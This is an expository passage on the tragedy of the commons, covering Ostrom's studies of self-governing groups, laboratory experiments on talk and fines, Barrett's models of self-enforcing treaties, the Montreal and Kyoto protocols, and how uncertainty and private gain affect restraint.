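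In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) compared how such groups work on several continents. The Swiss village of Törbel has had written rules for its high meadows for centuries. Under a rule from 1517, no villager could send more cows to the meadows in summer than he could feed over the winter. This limited each herd to what its owner could feed with hay from his private land, and neighbours could check by counting the cows. The official who fined offenders kept half the money, so he had a reason to look for them.

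In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. Their cooperative began experimenting with rules in the early 1970s, and after more than a decade it had a system based on a list of named fishing spots. Every September the fishers drew lots for starting positions, and each boat then moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The system needed no paid inspectors because a fisher who found someone else in his spot had good reason to complain.

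Ostrom also studied two other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where the fishers never established effective rules and continued to waste much of the value of their catch.

Elinor Ostrom drew eight design principles from arrangements for sharing resources that had lasted. In these arrangements, everyone knows the resource's boundaries and who may use it. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people who live under them can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences, and users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Higher authorities accept the users' right to make rules. If the resource is part of a larger system, local bodies work within larger ones.

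None of these principles requires users to be unselfish. Boundaries keep N from growing, while monitoring and penalties reduce the gain from taking too much. However, Ostrom (1998) points out in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that admitting fewer people leaves fewer to break the rules but also fewer to watch for offenders or help pay for a guard.

The principles came from arrangements that had already survived, so they do not prove that a failing group could rescue itself by adopting them. Ostrom cites a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal that provides some further evidence. Farmers with crude dams of mud, rock and timber grew more than farmers who depended on modern concrete works run by national agencies. Better engineering evidently did not make up for worse management, though the farmers' systems may also have had easier sites.

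Changes to the same resource over time are better evidence. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised their land and water. Local limits on use lost their legal force, but the governments lacked the money and staff to enforce new ones. According to Ostrom, this turned working commons into open access in practice, the situation that Hardin expected an outside authority to cure. Researchers have documented the damage to forests in Thailand, Nepal, India and parts of Africa.

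Hardin narrowed his claim in the 1990s, when he wrote about the tragedy of the "unmanaged" commons and said that he should have put that word in his original title. The narrower claim leaves open which groups succeed in managing a commons. Ostrom (2002) still listed the effects of group size and of differences between members among the subject's theoretical puzzles.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

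Villagers usually both talk and punish, so field studies cannot easily separate the effects of the two. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) separated them in an experiment, reported in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. The title alludes to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that agreements without a sword to enforce them are only words.

Eight people at computer terminals each received 10 or 25 tokens a round to divide between two markets. The first always paid 5 cents a token. The second was the shared resource, and each token there paid 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group had put in. The group would earn the most by putting 36 tokens in the second market, but in the selfish equilibrium each player puts in 8, for a total of 64. This is the pasture model with N = 8 on a different scale, so selfish and rational players should keep 40 per cent of the possible gain.

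Groups with 10 tokens each came close to that figure when they could not communicate. Ostrom reports that they kept 37 per cent on average. Groups with 25 tokens kept −3 per cent, so they would have done slightly better by leaving the resource alone.

Few players invested 8 tokens. Many followed a rule of thumb, putting in more when the second market had just paid over 5 cents a token and less when it had paid under 5. Gordon's fishermen behave the same way, entering whenever the average return covers their costs, and this pushes a group towards zero gain. Investment rose until returns collapsed, then fell and rose again. Peter Deadman later programmed artificial players with similar rules of thumb and got the same swings. With 25 tokens, poor reasoning made the results worse than the bad incentive alone would have.

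In another version, the players talked face to face before each round after the tenth. They then returned to their terminals and decided in private. Afterwards they learned only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who. Standard game theory predicts that such talk will have no effect, because nobody can enforce a promise.

Letting players talk to each other had a large effect. Groups with 10 tokens came close to 100 per cent of the possible gain, and players broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions, or about 5 per cent of the time. With 25 tokens, which allowed a cheat to take much more, groups reached 62 per cent and players broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time. Players could punish cheats only by scolding the whole room. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and a remark like this was often enough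 to make the offender return to the agreement.

The researchers also tested fines in games where players could not talk. Players could see what each of the others had invested and could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine one of them 10 to 80 cents. A selfish player should never pay, since the whole group benefits from a fine while one person bears the cost. Players nonetheless fined one another often. Most fines fell on heavy investors, but a few looked like blind revenge by those investors on cautious players they suspected of having fined them.

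In another version, experienced players could decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much each person should invest. The table shows Ostrom's reported figures for players with 25 tokens.

| Conditions | Share of possible gain | After subtracting fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | No fines |
| Talk before every round | 62% | No fines |
| Fines, no talk | 39% | No improvement |
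| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Group adopts its own agreement and fines | 93% | Not reported |
| Group declines to do so | 56% | Not reported |

Fines alone produced no net benefit because they used up the modest gains they brought. After a single discussion, fines helped the players keep to their agreement, perhaps because everyone then knew what a fine was for.

Only six groups had the chance to write their own agreements, and four did. Players in those four broke their agreement 4 per cent of the time, compared with a defection rate of 42 per cent in the other two. The gap may exist simply because groups that can agree on rules contain more cooperative people. Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues compared rules that participants chose with rules that experimenters imposed in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, and found no significant difference in outcomes.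 Helping to make the rules may matter more in a village, where people have to live with those rules for decades.

Janssen, Lee and Tyson report that researchers have replicated the effect of talk in various kinds of social dilemma. Talk helps less when the temptation to overuse the resource is greater. In *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, Mestelman (2014) writes that it brings groups to nearly 100 per cent of the best result when the stakes are small and about 60 per cent when they are larger.

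Later evidence gives less support to fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes an experiment in which fines imposed by players failed to increase cooperation or the yield, whether or not the players could also make informal agreements. The agreements were much more effective. A later study that Ostrom worked on had players move around a computerised world collecting tokens that grew back, and the university's announcement was headlined *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

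Hobbes was therefore too pessimistic about small groups whose members can meet and know how much use the resource can sustain. But these players had little money at stake, and none of them could leave the room and keep using the resource.

### Treaties without an enforcer

States can negotiate, but any state can refuse to sign a treaty, most treaties allow members to leave, and no world government can fine states for doing either. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied what states can still achieve under these conditions. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

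The pasture shows how hard this condition is to meet. If five users form a treaty and split the highest possible total income equally, each earns 0.05. If one leaves, the other four still act as a single user, so the pasture in effect has two users, and each earns 1/9. The leaver keeps all of its share, about 0.11, while the four members split theirs and get about 0.028 each. Leaving more than doubles a member's income, so the treaty collapses.

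In a simple version of Barrett's model, each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, including itself. Cutting q units costs the country q²/2, so one more unit costs about q. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it more than it gains. In a treaty with k members, each member counts the benefit to all k, so each cuts k units.

A member that leaves goes back to cutting 1 unit, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. It also loses some benefits. Its own cuts fall by k − 1, and each of the k − 1 remaining members cuts one unit less, because it now has one fewer partner to consider. The leaver therefore loses 2(k − 1) in all, and staying is worthwhile only if

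2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

Dividing both sides by k − 1 gives 2 ≥ (k + 1)/2, so k can be at most 3. A treaty with more than three members is unstable, no matter how many countries share the problem.

Without a treaty, the twenty countries make total cuts of 20 units. Full cooperation would raise the total to 400. A treaty among three countries raises it to 26 and secures about 3 per cent of the possible gain.

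Treaties with more members can be stable under other assumptions about costs and benefits. But Barrett found that this happens mainly when cooperation would add little, either because countries would do nearly as much without a treaty or because further cuts would bring little benefit. A large number of signatories is therefore poor evidence that a treaty has changed what countries do.

Negotiators often use a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back that binds only if others hold back too. Suppose the treaty takes effect only if all twenty countries ratify it, so any one country can block it. A country that refuses earns 19.5, the same as with no treaty. A country that ratifies earns 200 if the others do too, so all twenty should ratify.

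The difficulty comes once the treaty is in force, because a country that then leaves earns 361.5 if the other nineteen carry on. They could threaten to abandon the treaty in response, but this would cut their own income from 181.5 each to 19.5, so the leaver has good reason to doubt them. The threat of permanent selfishness in the repeated pasture game is weakened by the same problem, since a punishment deters only if the others would be willing to carry it out.

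### Montreal and Kyoto

Two well-known treaties on the atmosphere could take effect only once enough countries had ratified them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. It required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries. It required ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

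The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, and members soon agreed to phase out CFCs instead of halving their use. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty, and countries have since eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals it originally covered. The Kyoto Protocol did not take effect until 2005. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Global emissions continued to rise, although most countries that kept their targets met them, some by buying credits and others because their industries had shrunk after the collapse of communism.

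Economics explains much of the difference. Around the time of the Montreal negotiations, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing skin cancer. Cutting CFCs would have brought Americans more than $1.3 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted. In Olson's terms, the countries affected by ozone loss were a privileged group, since at least one member had good reason to act alone. A few chemical companies also made most of the CFCs, and they were developing substitutes to sell.

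Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and factories in every country. Cutting emissions looked expensive in the 1990s, and most of the benefits of any one country's cuts would go to other countries and later generations. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for China, India or other developing countries. Months before the final negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

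The Montreal Protocol's design also mattered, because most countries were not in the same position as the United States. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, later, exporting to them. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers or customers in member countries, and the loss grew as more countries joined. Barrett sees these trade restrictions as central, because they made joining attractive once enough others had joined. From 1990 a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes.

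The pollution model shows roughly how strong such a restriction must be. With all twenty countries in the treaty, each would gain 161.5 by leaving. If losing trade with each of the other nineteen reduced a leaver's payoff by at least 8.5, leaving would bring no net gain. The members must also be willing to give up the trade, which is easier when the restriction covers one group of chemicals with good substitutes than when it covers everything made with fossil fuel.

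The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable restriction. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty. But it could avoid this by refusing to accept a target for that period or by leaving the protocol, as Canada did.

The ratification condition did bring Kyoto into force, but once the United States had refused to ratify, the treaty could not reach the required 55 per cent without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. The treaty's target required little of Russia, because its emissions had already fallen far below the limit.

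## What uncertainty does to restraint over a shared resource

The players in the token experiments knew exactly what each investment would earn, and the countries in the pollution model knew what each unit of cuts was worth. People who share a real resource often know much less. A fishing crew may be unsure how many fish there are, how far the stock can fall before it stops recovering, and how much a collapse would cost them.

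These are uncertainties about the size of the resource, the location of a dangerous threshold and the damage from crossing it. When a user takes one more unit, their own expected loss rises by

(increase in the chance of crossing the limit) × (average damage if the group crosses it)

Uncertainty about the size or the threshold changes the first factor. Uncertainty about the damage changes neither factor if the average damage stays the same, so it should not affect a user who cares only about average outcomes.

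### A pool of unknown size

Researchers study uncertainty about a resource's size with a game in which each of five people privately requests points from a common pool. If the requests total more than the pool contains, nobody gets anything. Otherwise, all five get what they asked for.

When everyone knows that the pool holds 500 points, each of the five players can ask for 100. This is an equilibrium, because a player who asked for 101 would push the total over 500 and get nothing. It is also the best the group can do, so the players only need to expect one another to ask for an equal share.

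Now suppose that the pool could hold any amount from 0 to 1,000, all equally likely. A total request of X succeeds with probability 1 − X/1,000, so a player who asks for xᵢ can expect

xᵢ(1 − X/1,000)

Apart from the scale, this is the same formula as a herder's income from the shared pasture, and it has the same selfish equilibrium. Each player asks for 167 points, and the pool covers the total of 833 only one time in six. The players earn an average of 28 points each, but would have averaged 50 if each had asked for 100. The average pool is still 500 and nobody has misjudged anything, but uncertainty about the pool's size has turned a coordination problem into a tragedy of the commons.

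A little uncertainty about the size of a shared pool should make players request less, but a lot should make them request more. If the pool holds between α and β points, and β is less than (n + 1)/n times α, each of n players should request α/n, because a safe share of the minimum is worth more than a gamble on a larger amount. If the range is wider, each should request β/(n + 1). For five players and an average pool of 500 points, the switch comes when the range, β − α, is about 91 points. As the range widens, each player's request should therefore fall from 100 points to 91, then rise to 130 at a range of 560.

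In *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990) had groups play 30 such games. The pool averaged 500 points, and the range of its possible sizes was 0, 500 or 1,000 points. As the range widened, players requested more, expected others to request more and overestimated the pool. A later experiment used ranges from 10 to 560 points to test the prediction that requests would fall and then rise as the range widened. Mantilla (2018) reports in *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* that only 31 of the 60 players showed this pattern, and that players generally reacted less to the range than the equilibrium implies.

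The equilibrium does not involve overestimates, so they need a separate explanation. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) lists three that researchers have proposed. People may take a wide range of possible sizes as a sign of a large average. They may be optimistic because everyone would like the pool to be large. Or they may want more for themselves and raise their estimate to excuse it.

De Kwaadsteniet (2007), in *Uncertainty in social dilemmas*, cites some evidence against the idea that people simply misread the range. In his own experiment, a questionnaire sorted Leiden University students into those who preferred equal outcomes and those who put themselves first. The students made requests from a pool of exactly 500 coins, a pool of somewhere between 400 and 600, and a pool of somewhere between 100 and 900. Uncertainty affected the two groups' requests differently. Optimism does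 not obviously explain this, since both groups would gain from a larger pool. Selfish players may not need uncertainty as an excuse for taking more, either, because a known pool gives everyone an obvious fair share to request, while an uncertain one leaves more room for personal preference.

Players may also ask for more because the incentives favour it. *Equilibrium solutions for resource dilemmas* argues that the equilibrium explains the main pattern in the experiments, so requests could rise even if players estimated the pool perfectly.

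Uncertainty can also make it harder to blame anyone for taking too much. In a 1987 experiment that Mantilla describes, Rutte and colleagues told each subject that they were fifth of six people to draw from a pool. If the fourth person had not known the pool's size, subjects split what was left equally with the last person. If the fourth person had known it, subjects were more generous when much was left and more selfish when little was left. Scolding often worked in the token experiments, but it would presumably work less well where a shortage might just be bad luck.

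The prospect of future rounds does not necessarily produce restraint either. Botelho, Dinar and Rapoport ended the game as soon as total requests exceeded the unknown stock. Players could have prolonged it by holding back, but they made large requests early on, apparently because they expected others to do the same. They kept the resource going for longer when the uncertainty was smaller. In another experiment in Mantilla's survey, Joireman and colleagues told participants drawing from an imaginary reservoir that it was almost exhausted. Participants took less for three rounds, then returned to their earlier level when the water did not run out.

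More recent work tries to separate uncertainty about the resource from uncertainty about other people. In *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty* (Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell, 2025), 83 pairs shared a resource over several rounds. Uncertainty about the resource predicted how much players took, but uncertainty about the other player did not. This result may not hold in larger groups, where each person has more people to be uncertain about. *Group Size and Threshold Uncertainty in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas* (Brookins and Watts, 2025) extends the theory to cases where users know neither the size of the resource nor how many people share it.

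### Paying to avoid a collective loss

In the pool game, restraint means asking for less. Climate change also requires people to pay for something, such as cleaner energy, before they know whether others will do the same. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) studied this with a known target and an uncertain loss.

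Six players each started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the risk was 90 per cent, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reused the design.

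Some of these failures made financial sense. If all six paid their share of €20, each kept €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €36 when the risk was 10 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and only €4 when it was 90 per cent. The failures at 90 per cent are puzzling because every member would have been better off if the group had reached the target. The experiment is less informative about uncertainty itself, because lowering the risk also lowered the average loss.

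### Known and uncertain thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) kept the averages fixed and varied only the uncertainty. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player had ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every player in the group €0.05, representing the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If the group fell short of a threshold, each player also lost €15.

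Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged individual amounts. Neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. The players played five practice games with changing partners, then one game for real money.

If everyone knows the threshold is 150 chips, a player who expects each of the others to give 15 is better off giving 15 too. That player ends up with €12.50, but would get only €2.75 by giving nothing, because the group would miss the threshold. If nobody else gives anything, one player cannot reach 150 alone and should also give nothing, so everyone finishes at −€4. (A separate €20 payment covered such losses.) Both outcomes are equilibria, but everyone prefers the first, so the players only have to trust one another to aim for it.

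Suppose instead that the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. The group does best by contributing all 200 chips, which leaves each player with €10. But a player who keeps the ten expensive chips while the others contribute everything saves €10. The group's total falls to 190, so the risk of the loss is only 10 per cent, and the player's expected payoff is €18.

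If all ten reason this way, they contribute only 100 chips, almost certainly cross the threshold and are left with nothing. Even the cheap chips are then no longer worth contributing, because withholding them barely changes the risk. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, and each player finishes at −€4.

How much uncertainty it takes to cause this depends on the value of one more expensive chip. It costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the player who gives it, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold lies within a range of R chips, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/R, which is worth 15/R. The player should therefore give the chip only if

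15/R ≥ 0.95

or R is at most 15.8. When R is 100, the chip is worth just €0.20 to the player who gives it but €2 to the group as a whole.

The results of the first experiment fit this reasoning well. Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, and in each of the other two, one player gave far less than promised. When players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, nine of the ten groups contributed so little that they were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had only a 7 per cent chance of avoiding it. Players in these groups proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged about 158 per group, but gave only 77. More than a third of the players gave exactly ten, the number of cheap chips they had.

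Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then added three narrower ranges to test whether behaviour changed near 15.8. In the table below, the chip values follow from the payoffs, and the other figures are their results for ten groups in each version.

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its giver | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups sure to avoid the loss |
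|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 151 | 98% | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 80% | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | 55% | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | 46% | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | 18% | 0 |

In the version with a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of doing so. With a range of 140 to 160, every group gave fewer than 140 chips and so had no chance. The people in these groups knew much more about the threshold than those in the 100 to 200 version, but this knowledge helped them little.

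This gives little hope that better science will lead countries to act. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 raised contributions by almost half but did not save any group. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a climate tipping point may be wrong, or may come too late for countries to do much. Similarly, fish that gather in schools can be easy to catch until shortly before the stock collapses, so good catches do not show that the threshold is far away.

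The limit of 15.8 depends on these payoffs. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, one more chip would be worth giving even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. A large enough loss can therefore sustain cooperation even when the threshold is very uncertain. The cost of holding back matters just as much, since lowering the price of the expensive chips would also raise the limit.

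Known thresholds are a partial exception to the earlier finding that treaties achieve little when cooperation matters most. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* argues that when countries know the threshold and gain enough by avoiding it, "nature herself enforces an agreement". A country that cut its contribution would bring the disaster on itself, so the other members would not need to punish it. When the threshold is too uncertain for this, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions like those of the Montreal Protocol, or technical standards that become more attractive as more countries adopt them. A treaty on ship pollution used such standards to limit the oil that tankers release into the sea.

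All of these players knew the odds, but some players in the experiment reported in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* did not. Every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Uncertainty generally made success less likely, most of all when players did not know how probable each threshold was. Groups did better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. Theory does not settle whether unknown odds should make things worse. In *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons*, Aflaki models the pool game and finds that unknown odds may reduce consumption, even though a wider range with known odds may increase it.

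### Uncertainty about the damage

The 2012 experiment also included a version in which the threshold was exactly 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups avoided the loss, and on average they contributed slightly more than groups that knew it would be €15. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, every group crossed the threshold, just as when only the threshold was uncertain.

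The payoffs explain why uncertainty about the size of the loss made so little difference. If the others give 15 chips each, a player who also gives 15 avoids the whole loss at a cost of €5.25, after counting the return on those chips. That is worthwhile whether the loss is €10 or €20, so players had no reason to wait for the exact figure. When the threshold was uncertain, however, nobody could know whether 150 chips were enough.

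The experiment shows only that people cooperate when an uncertain loss is always large enough to justify the cost of avoiding it. It did not test a loss that averages €15 but might be as low as €2. Such a loss would still be worth avoiding, but players who hoped for a low figure might be tempted not to pay. It also did not test what happens when players disagree about the average.

Misjudgement does not seem to explain the failures either. The players' average estimates of the threshold and the loss were close to the true averages, unlike the estimates in the pool experiments. Barrett and Dannenberg also found that most players were risk-averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower average payoff for a more certain one, but risk aversion had no detectable effect on their contributions.

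### When uncertainty encourages restraint

The main argument that uncertainty can help relies heavily on risk aversion. In *Can Uncertainty Alleviate the Commons Problem?*, Bramoullé and Treich (2009) consider countries that gain from their own emissions and suffer damage that depends on everyone's. The damage is uncertain, and the uncertainty grows with total pollution. A country that emits less gives up some income but faces a smaller risk, so cutting emissions works like buying insurance. The other countries also benefit.

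Bramoullé and Treich illustrate the effect with two polluters. Each gains one unit of income per unit of emissions, and each suffers damage equal to half the square of their total emissions, multiplied by a factor that averages 2. If the factor is always 2, each emits 0.25 in equilibrium, and the damage cancels the whole gain. Together they would do best by emitting 0.125 each. Bramoullé and Treich then made the factor uncertain, for example 13 with a probability of one in twelve and 1 otherwise. In their simulations, risk-averse polluters always emitted less than 0.25 and were better off than under certainty. Making the catastrophe rarer but more severe, with the same average, reduced emissions further and left the polluters even better off.

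Uncertainty can lead risk-averse countries to emit less, but they also dislike the uncertainty itself. They are better off overall only if the benefit of lower emissions outweighs the harm from facing that uncertainty. This is more likely in a large group, where selfish behaviour causes greater losses even without uncertainty.

The conflict with the threshold experiments arises mostly because holding back has different benefits in the two cases. When a resource collapses suddenly at an unknown threshold, a wider range of possible thresholds makes each unit of restraint less likely to be the one that prevents disaster, so uncertainty tends to encourage overuse. When every unit of pollution adds to the damage but nobody knows how severe it will be, greater uncertainty gives a risk-averse user more to gain from each unit of restraint, so users who fear the damage tend to hold back.

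Moderate risk aversion does not reverse the result in the pool game. *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* gives equilibria for players who value a payoff of x at x to the power of c, with c below 1 for risk-averse players. If c is one half, each player chooses a request xᵢ to maximise √xᵢ(β − X), so each of five players requests β/7 instead of β/6. That is 107 points when the range is 500 and 143 when it is 1,000. Both requests are smaller than those of players who ignore risk, but still larger than the 100 that each would request from a known pool.

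A resource of uncertain size need not have such a sharp limit, though. Bramoullé and Treich cite earlier theoretical work in which risk-averse firms exploit a stock less when its size is uncertain. However, Mantilla reviewed 33 experiments published between 1990 and 2014 and concluded that uncertainty about the environment reduced efficiency in most of them. The subjects in these experiments are usually students with small sums at stake, and people who could lose their livelihood, or a country that could lose its coast, might be much more cautious.

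The helpful effect also depends on the risk being shared. Bramoullé and Treich consider two polluting countries that face the same average damage, but the damage is uncertain for one and certain for the other. The country facing uncertain damage cuts its emissions to reduce its risk, and the other responds by emitting more, which makes the first cut back further. In equilibrium, the country at risk emits nothing and the other emits as much as both did before, so total pollution is unchanged.

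Insurance could also undo the benefit. Countries that pooled their climate risks would have less reason to limit their emissions, so Bramoullé and Treich suggest it may be unwise to set up such arrangements before dealing with the pollution. They also point out that if uncertainty already makes selfish countries emit less, those countries have less to gain from negotiating a treaty.

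## When private gain and uncertain judgement act together

Many real actors face the laboratories' problem and the herders' problem at once. They disagree about how much harm an initiative would do, and whoever launches it gains something the others do not. A small model with invented numbers can show how the two problems interact and why a remedy for one may not work on the other.

### A prize for going first

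Suppose any of five actors can launch an initiative worth −1 to the group. They share the harm equally, so each loses 0.2. The first to launch also gains b, which might come from a patent, a reputation or a military advantage. As before, each actor relies on an estimate, e, whose error has a standard deviation of 1.

Each actor looks after itself and assumes that nobody else will launch. It expects its own share of the effect to be e/5, so it launches if e/5 + b is above zero, or

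e > −5b

When b is zero, this is the rule that the five naive laboratories followed. Selfishness makes no difference in that case, because a fifth of a negative number is still negative. A prize of 0.1 lowers the bar to −0.5, and a prize of 0.3 lowers it to −1.5. The chance that at least one actor launches is

1 − Φ(1 − 5b)⁵

As with the laboratories, pooling the estimates cuts the standard deviation of the error to 1/√5, so the chance of a launch becomes 1 − Φ(√5(1 − 5b)).

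| Private gain, b | At least one launches on its own estimate | A launch after pooling estimates | Who launches if all know the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 1.3% | Nobody |
| 0.1 | 84.2% | 13.2% | Nobody, if each trusts the others to hold back |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 86.8% | Everybody |

In the first row, the problem comes entirely from errors of judgement, and sharing information nearly solves it. Sharing information barely helps in the last row, because an actor that knows exactly how harmful the initiative is still has a reason to launch it. The actor gains 0.3 and bears only 0.2 of the harm, which leaves it 0.1 better off and the group as a whole 0.7 worse off.

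In the middle row, private gain and error act together. A prize of 0.1 is too small to tempt an actor that knows the truth, but it makes smaller errors dangerous. An actor will go ahead if it underestimates the harm by more than half, whereas without the prize it would have to mistake a harmful initiative for a good one.

The boundary between the two problems lies where b equals an actor's own share of the harm, which is 0.2 for five actors. With twenty actors the share falls to 0.05, so a prize of 0.1 would tempt all of them even with perfect knowledge. Enlarging the group therefore does damage twice over, by adding chances of a large error and by shrinking the part of the harm that each actor feels. (If b were above 1, a launch would make the group richer on balance, and the launcher could afford to compensate everyone else.)

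The model simplifies a real commons by assuming that the harm happens only once. A second launch adds no damage, so an actor that expects someone else to launch has no reason to stay out of the contest for the prize. On a real pasture, a herder who holds back always spares the grass a little, because every extra cow harms it further.

This can lead even an actor that makes no mistakes to launch. Let b be 0.1, and suppose one actor knows that the initiative is worth −1 while the other four rely on their noisy estimates. The chance that at least one of the four will launch is 77 per cent. If everyone who launches is equally likely to be first, the informed actor can expect to lose 0.154 by holding back and 0.145 by joining in. It therefore does better to launch an initiative it knows to be harmful, because at least one of the others will probably launch it by mistake.

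A prize also weakens the reasoning that should restrain well-meaning laboratories. A laboratory with nothing to gain needs to consider only the case in which its choice is decisive because no other laboratory launches. A laboratory that wants the prize must also consider the cases in which another one launches, because it might then come second.

### Which remedy suits which failure

| Remedy | When actors misjudge the harm | When launching pays despite known harm | What it requires |
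|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Works well, unless all make the same mistake | Does little | Honest and safe communication |
| Binding vote | Works well | Works if most voters lose from the launch | Obedience from those who lose the vote |
| Tax or liability | Leaves an honest optimist undeterred | Works if it is large enough | Knowledge of the gain or the harm, and a launcher who can pay |
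| Verification | Does little alone, but may reveal who else could launch | Makes penalties and promises credible | Preparations that others can see |
| Conditional commitments | Work if optimists keep a promise they disagree with | Work alone if the prize is smaller than an actor's share of the harm | Otherwise, a penalty for breaking them |

If the prize is 0.3, a fine of the same size would cancel it. But the actors would still make mistakes, so the chance of a launch would fall only from 99.7 to 57.8 per cent. If a court instead made the launcher compensate the other four for their losses, each actor would weigh the whole harm against its prize and launch if its estimate were above −0.3. The chance of a launch would then be 75.0 per cent.

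Pooling estimates alone leaves an 86.8 per cent chance. Adding liability reduces it to 5.9 per cent, and adding the fine instead reduces it to 1.3 per cent. Either remedy might seem nearly useless when tried alone, although the two together remove most of the danger.

A fine also discourages good initiatives, because actors pay it whether or not they do any harm. If a regulator charged every launcher 0.8, the harm that this initiative does to the other four, an initiative worth +1 would go unlaunched about 71 per cent of the time. Under liability, a launcher whose initiative turns out well owes nothing, but liability works poorly for a disaster so large that the launcher could never pay for it.

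A binding vote works well for both well-meaning optimists and selfish actors. Suppose one of five actors proposes a launch that would earn it 0.3 and the others nothing. The other four vote in favour only if their estimates are positive, so the proposal passes 8.8 per cent of the time, even with the proposer voting. A well-meaning optimist who loses the vote has reason to reconsider, because most of the group disagrees. Losing the vote doesn't reduce what a selfish actor would gain from launching, so somebody has to be able to stop that actor.

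Conditional commitments suit the middle case best. When the prize b is 0.1 and everyone knows the harm, an actor that trusts the others already wants to hold back, and verification can provide that trust. When b is 0.3, all five would still sign a promise that bound them only if everyone signed, because each would otherwise expect to lose 0.14 in the scramble, though each would then gain 0.1 by breaking the promise. Countries that share a fishery can respond to cheating by fishing more, but after a launch that does all its harm at once, the others can no longer respond by abandoning their own restraint.

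### Telling the two failures apart

An outsider who sees a launch usually cannot see either b or e. The actor will say it expected the initiative to do good, and may be sincere. Private gain can also change what people believe. Suppose the prospect of a prize leads each of five well-meaning actors to overestimate an initiative by 0.5, though they still judge it only by its effect on the group. The chance of a launch is then 84.2 per cent, or 13.2 per cent after pooling. Selfish actors with unbiased estimates and a prize of 0.1 have the same chances of a launch, so the two groups' behaviour would look the same.

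Private gain and uncertain judgement can easily act together in research careers. *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* mentions a historical precedent of researchers becoming advocates for deploying the technologies they study. Armstrong writes that scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous fought to defend their own area of research, which he considers natural in such a competitive field. Neither observation shows that the researchers were wrong, and their advocacy may partly be explained by the fact that people who believe in a technology are more likely to choose to work on it.

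The bias can also run the other way. In *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026), David Keith of the University of Chicago argues that scientists have had ample incentives for 25 years to find serious new risks in cooling the planet, and have found very few. If he is right about the incentives, finding so few is stronger evidence of safety than it would otherwise be.

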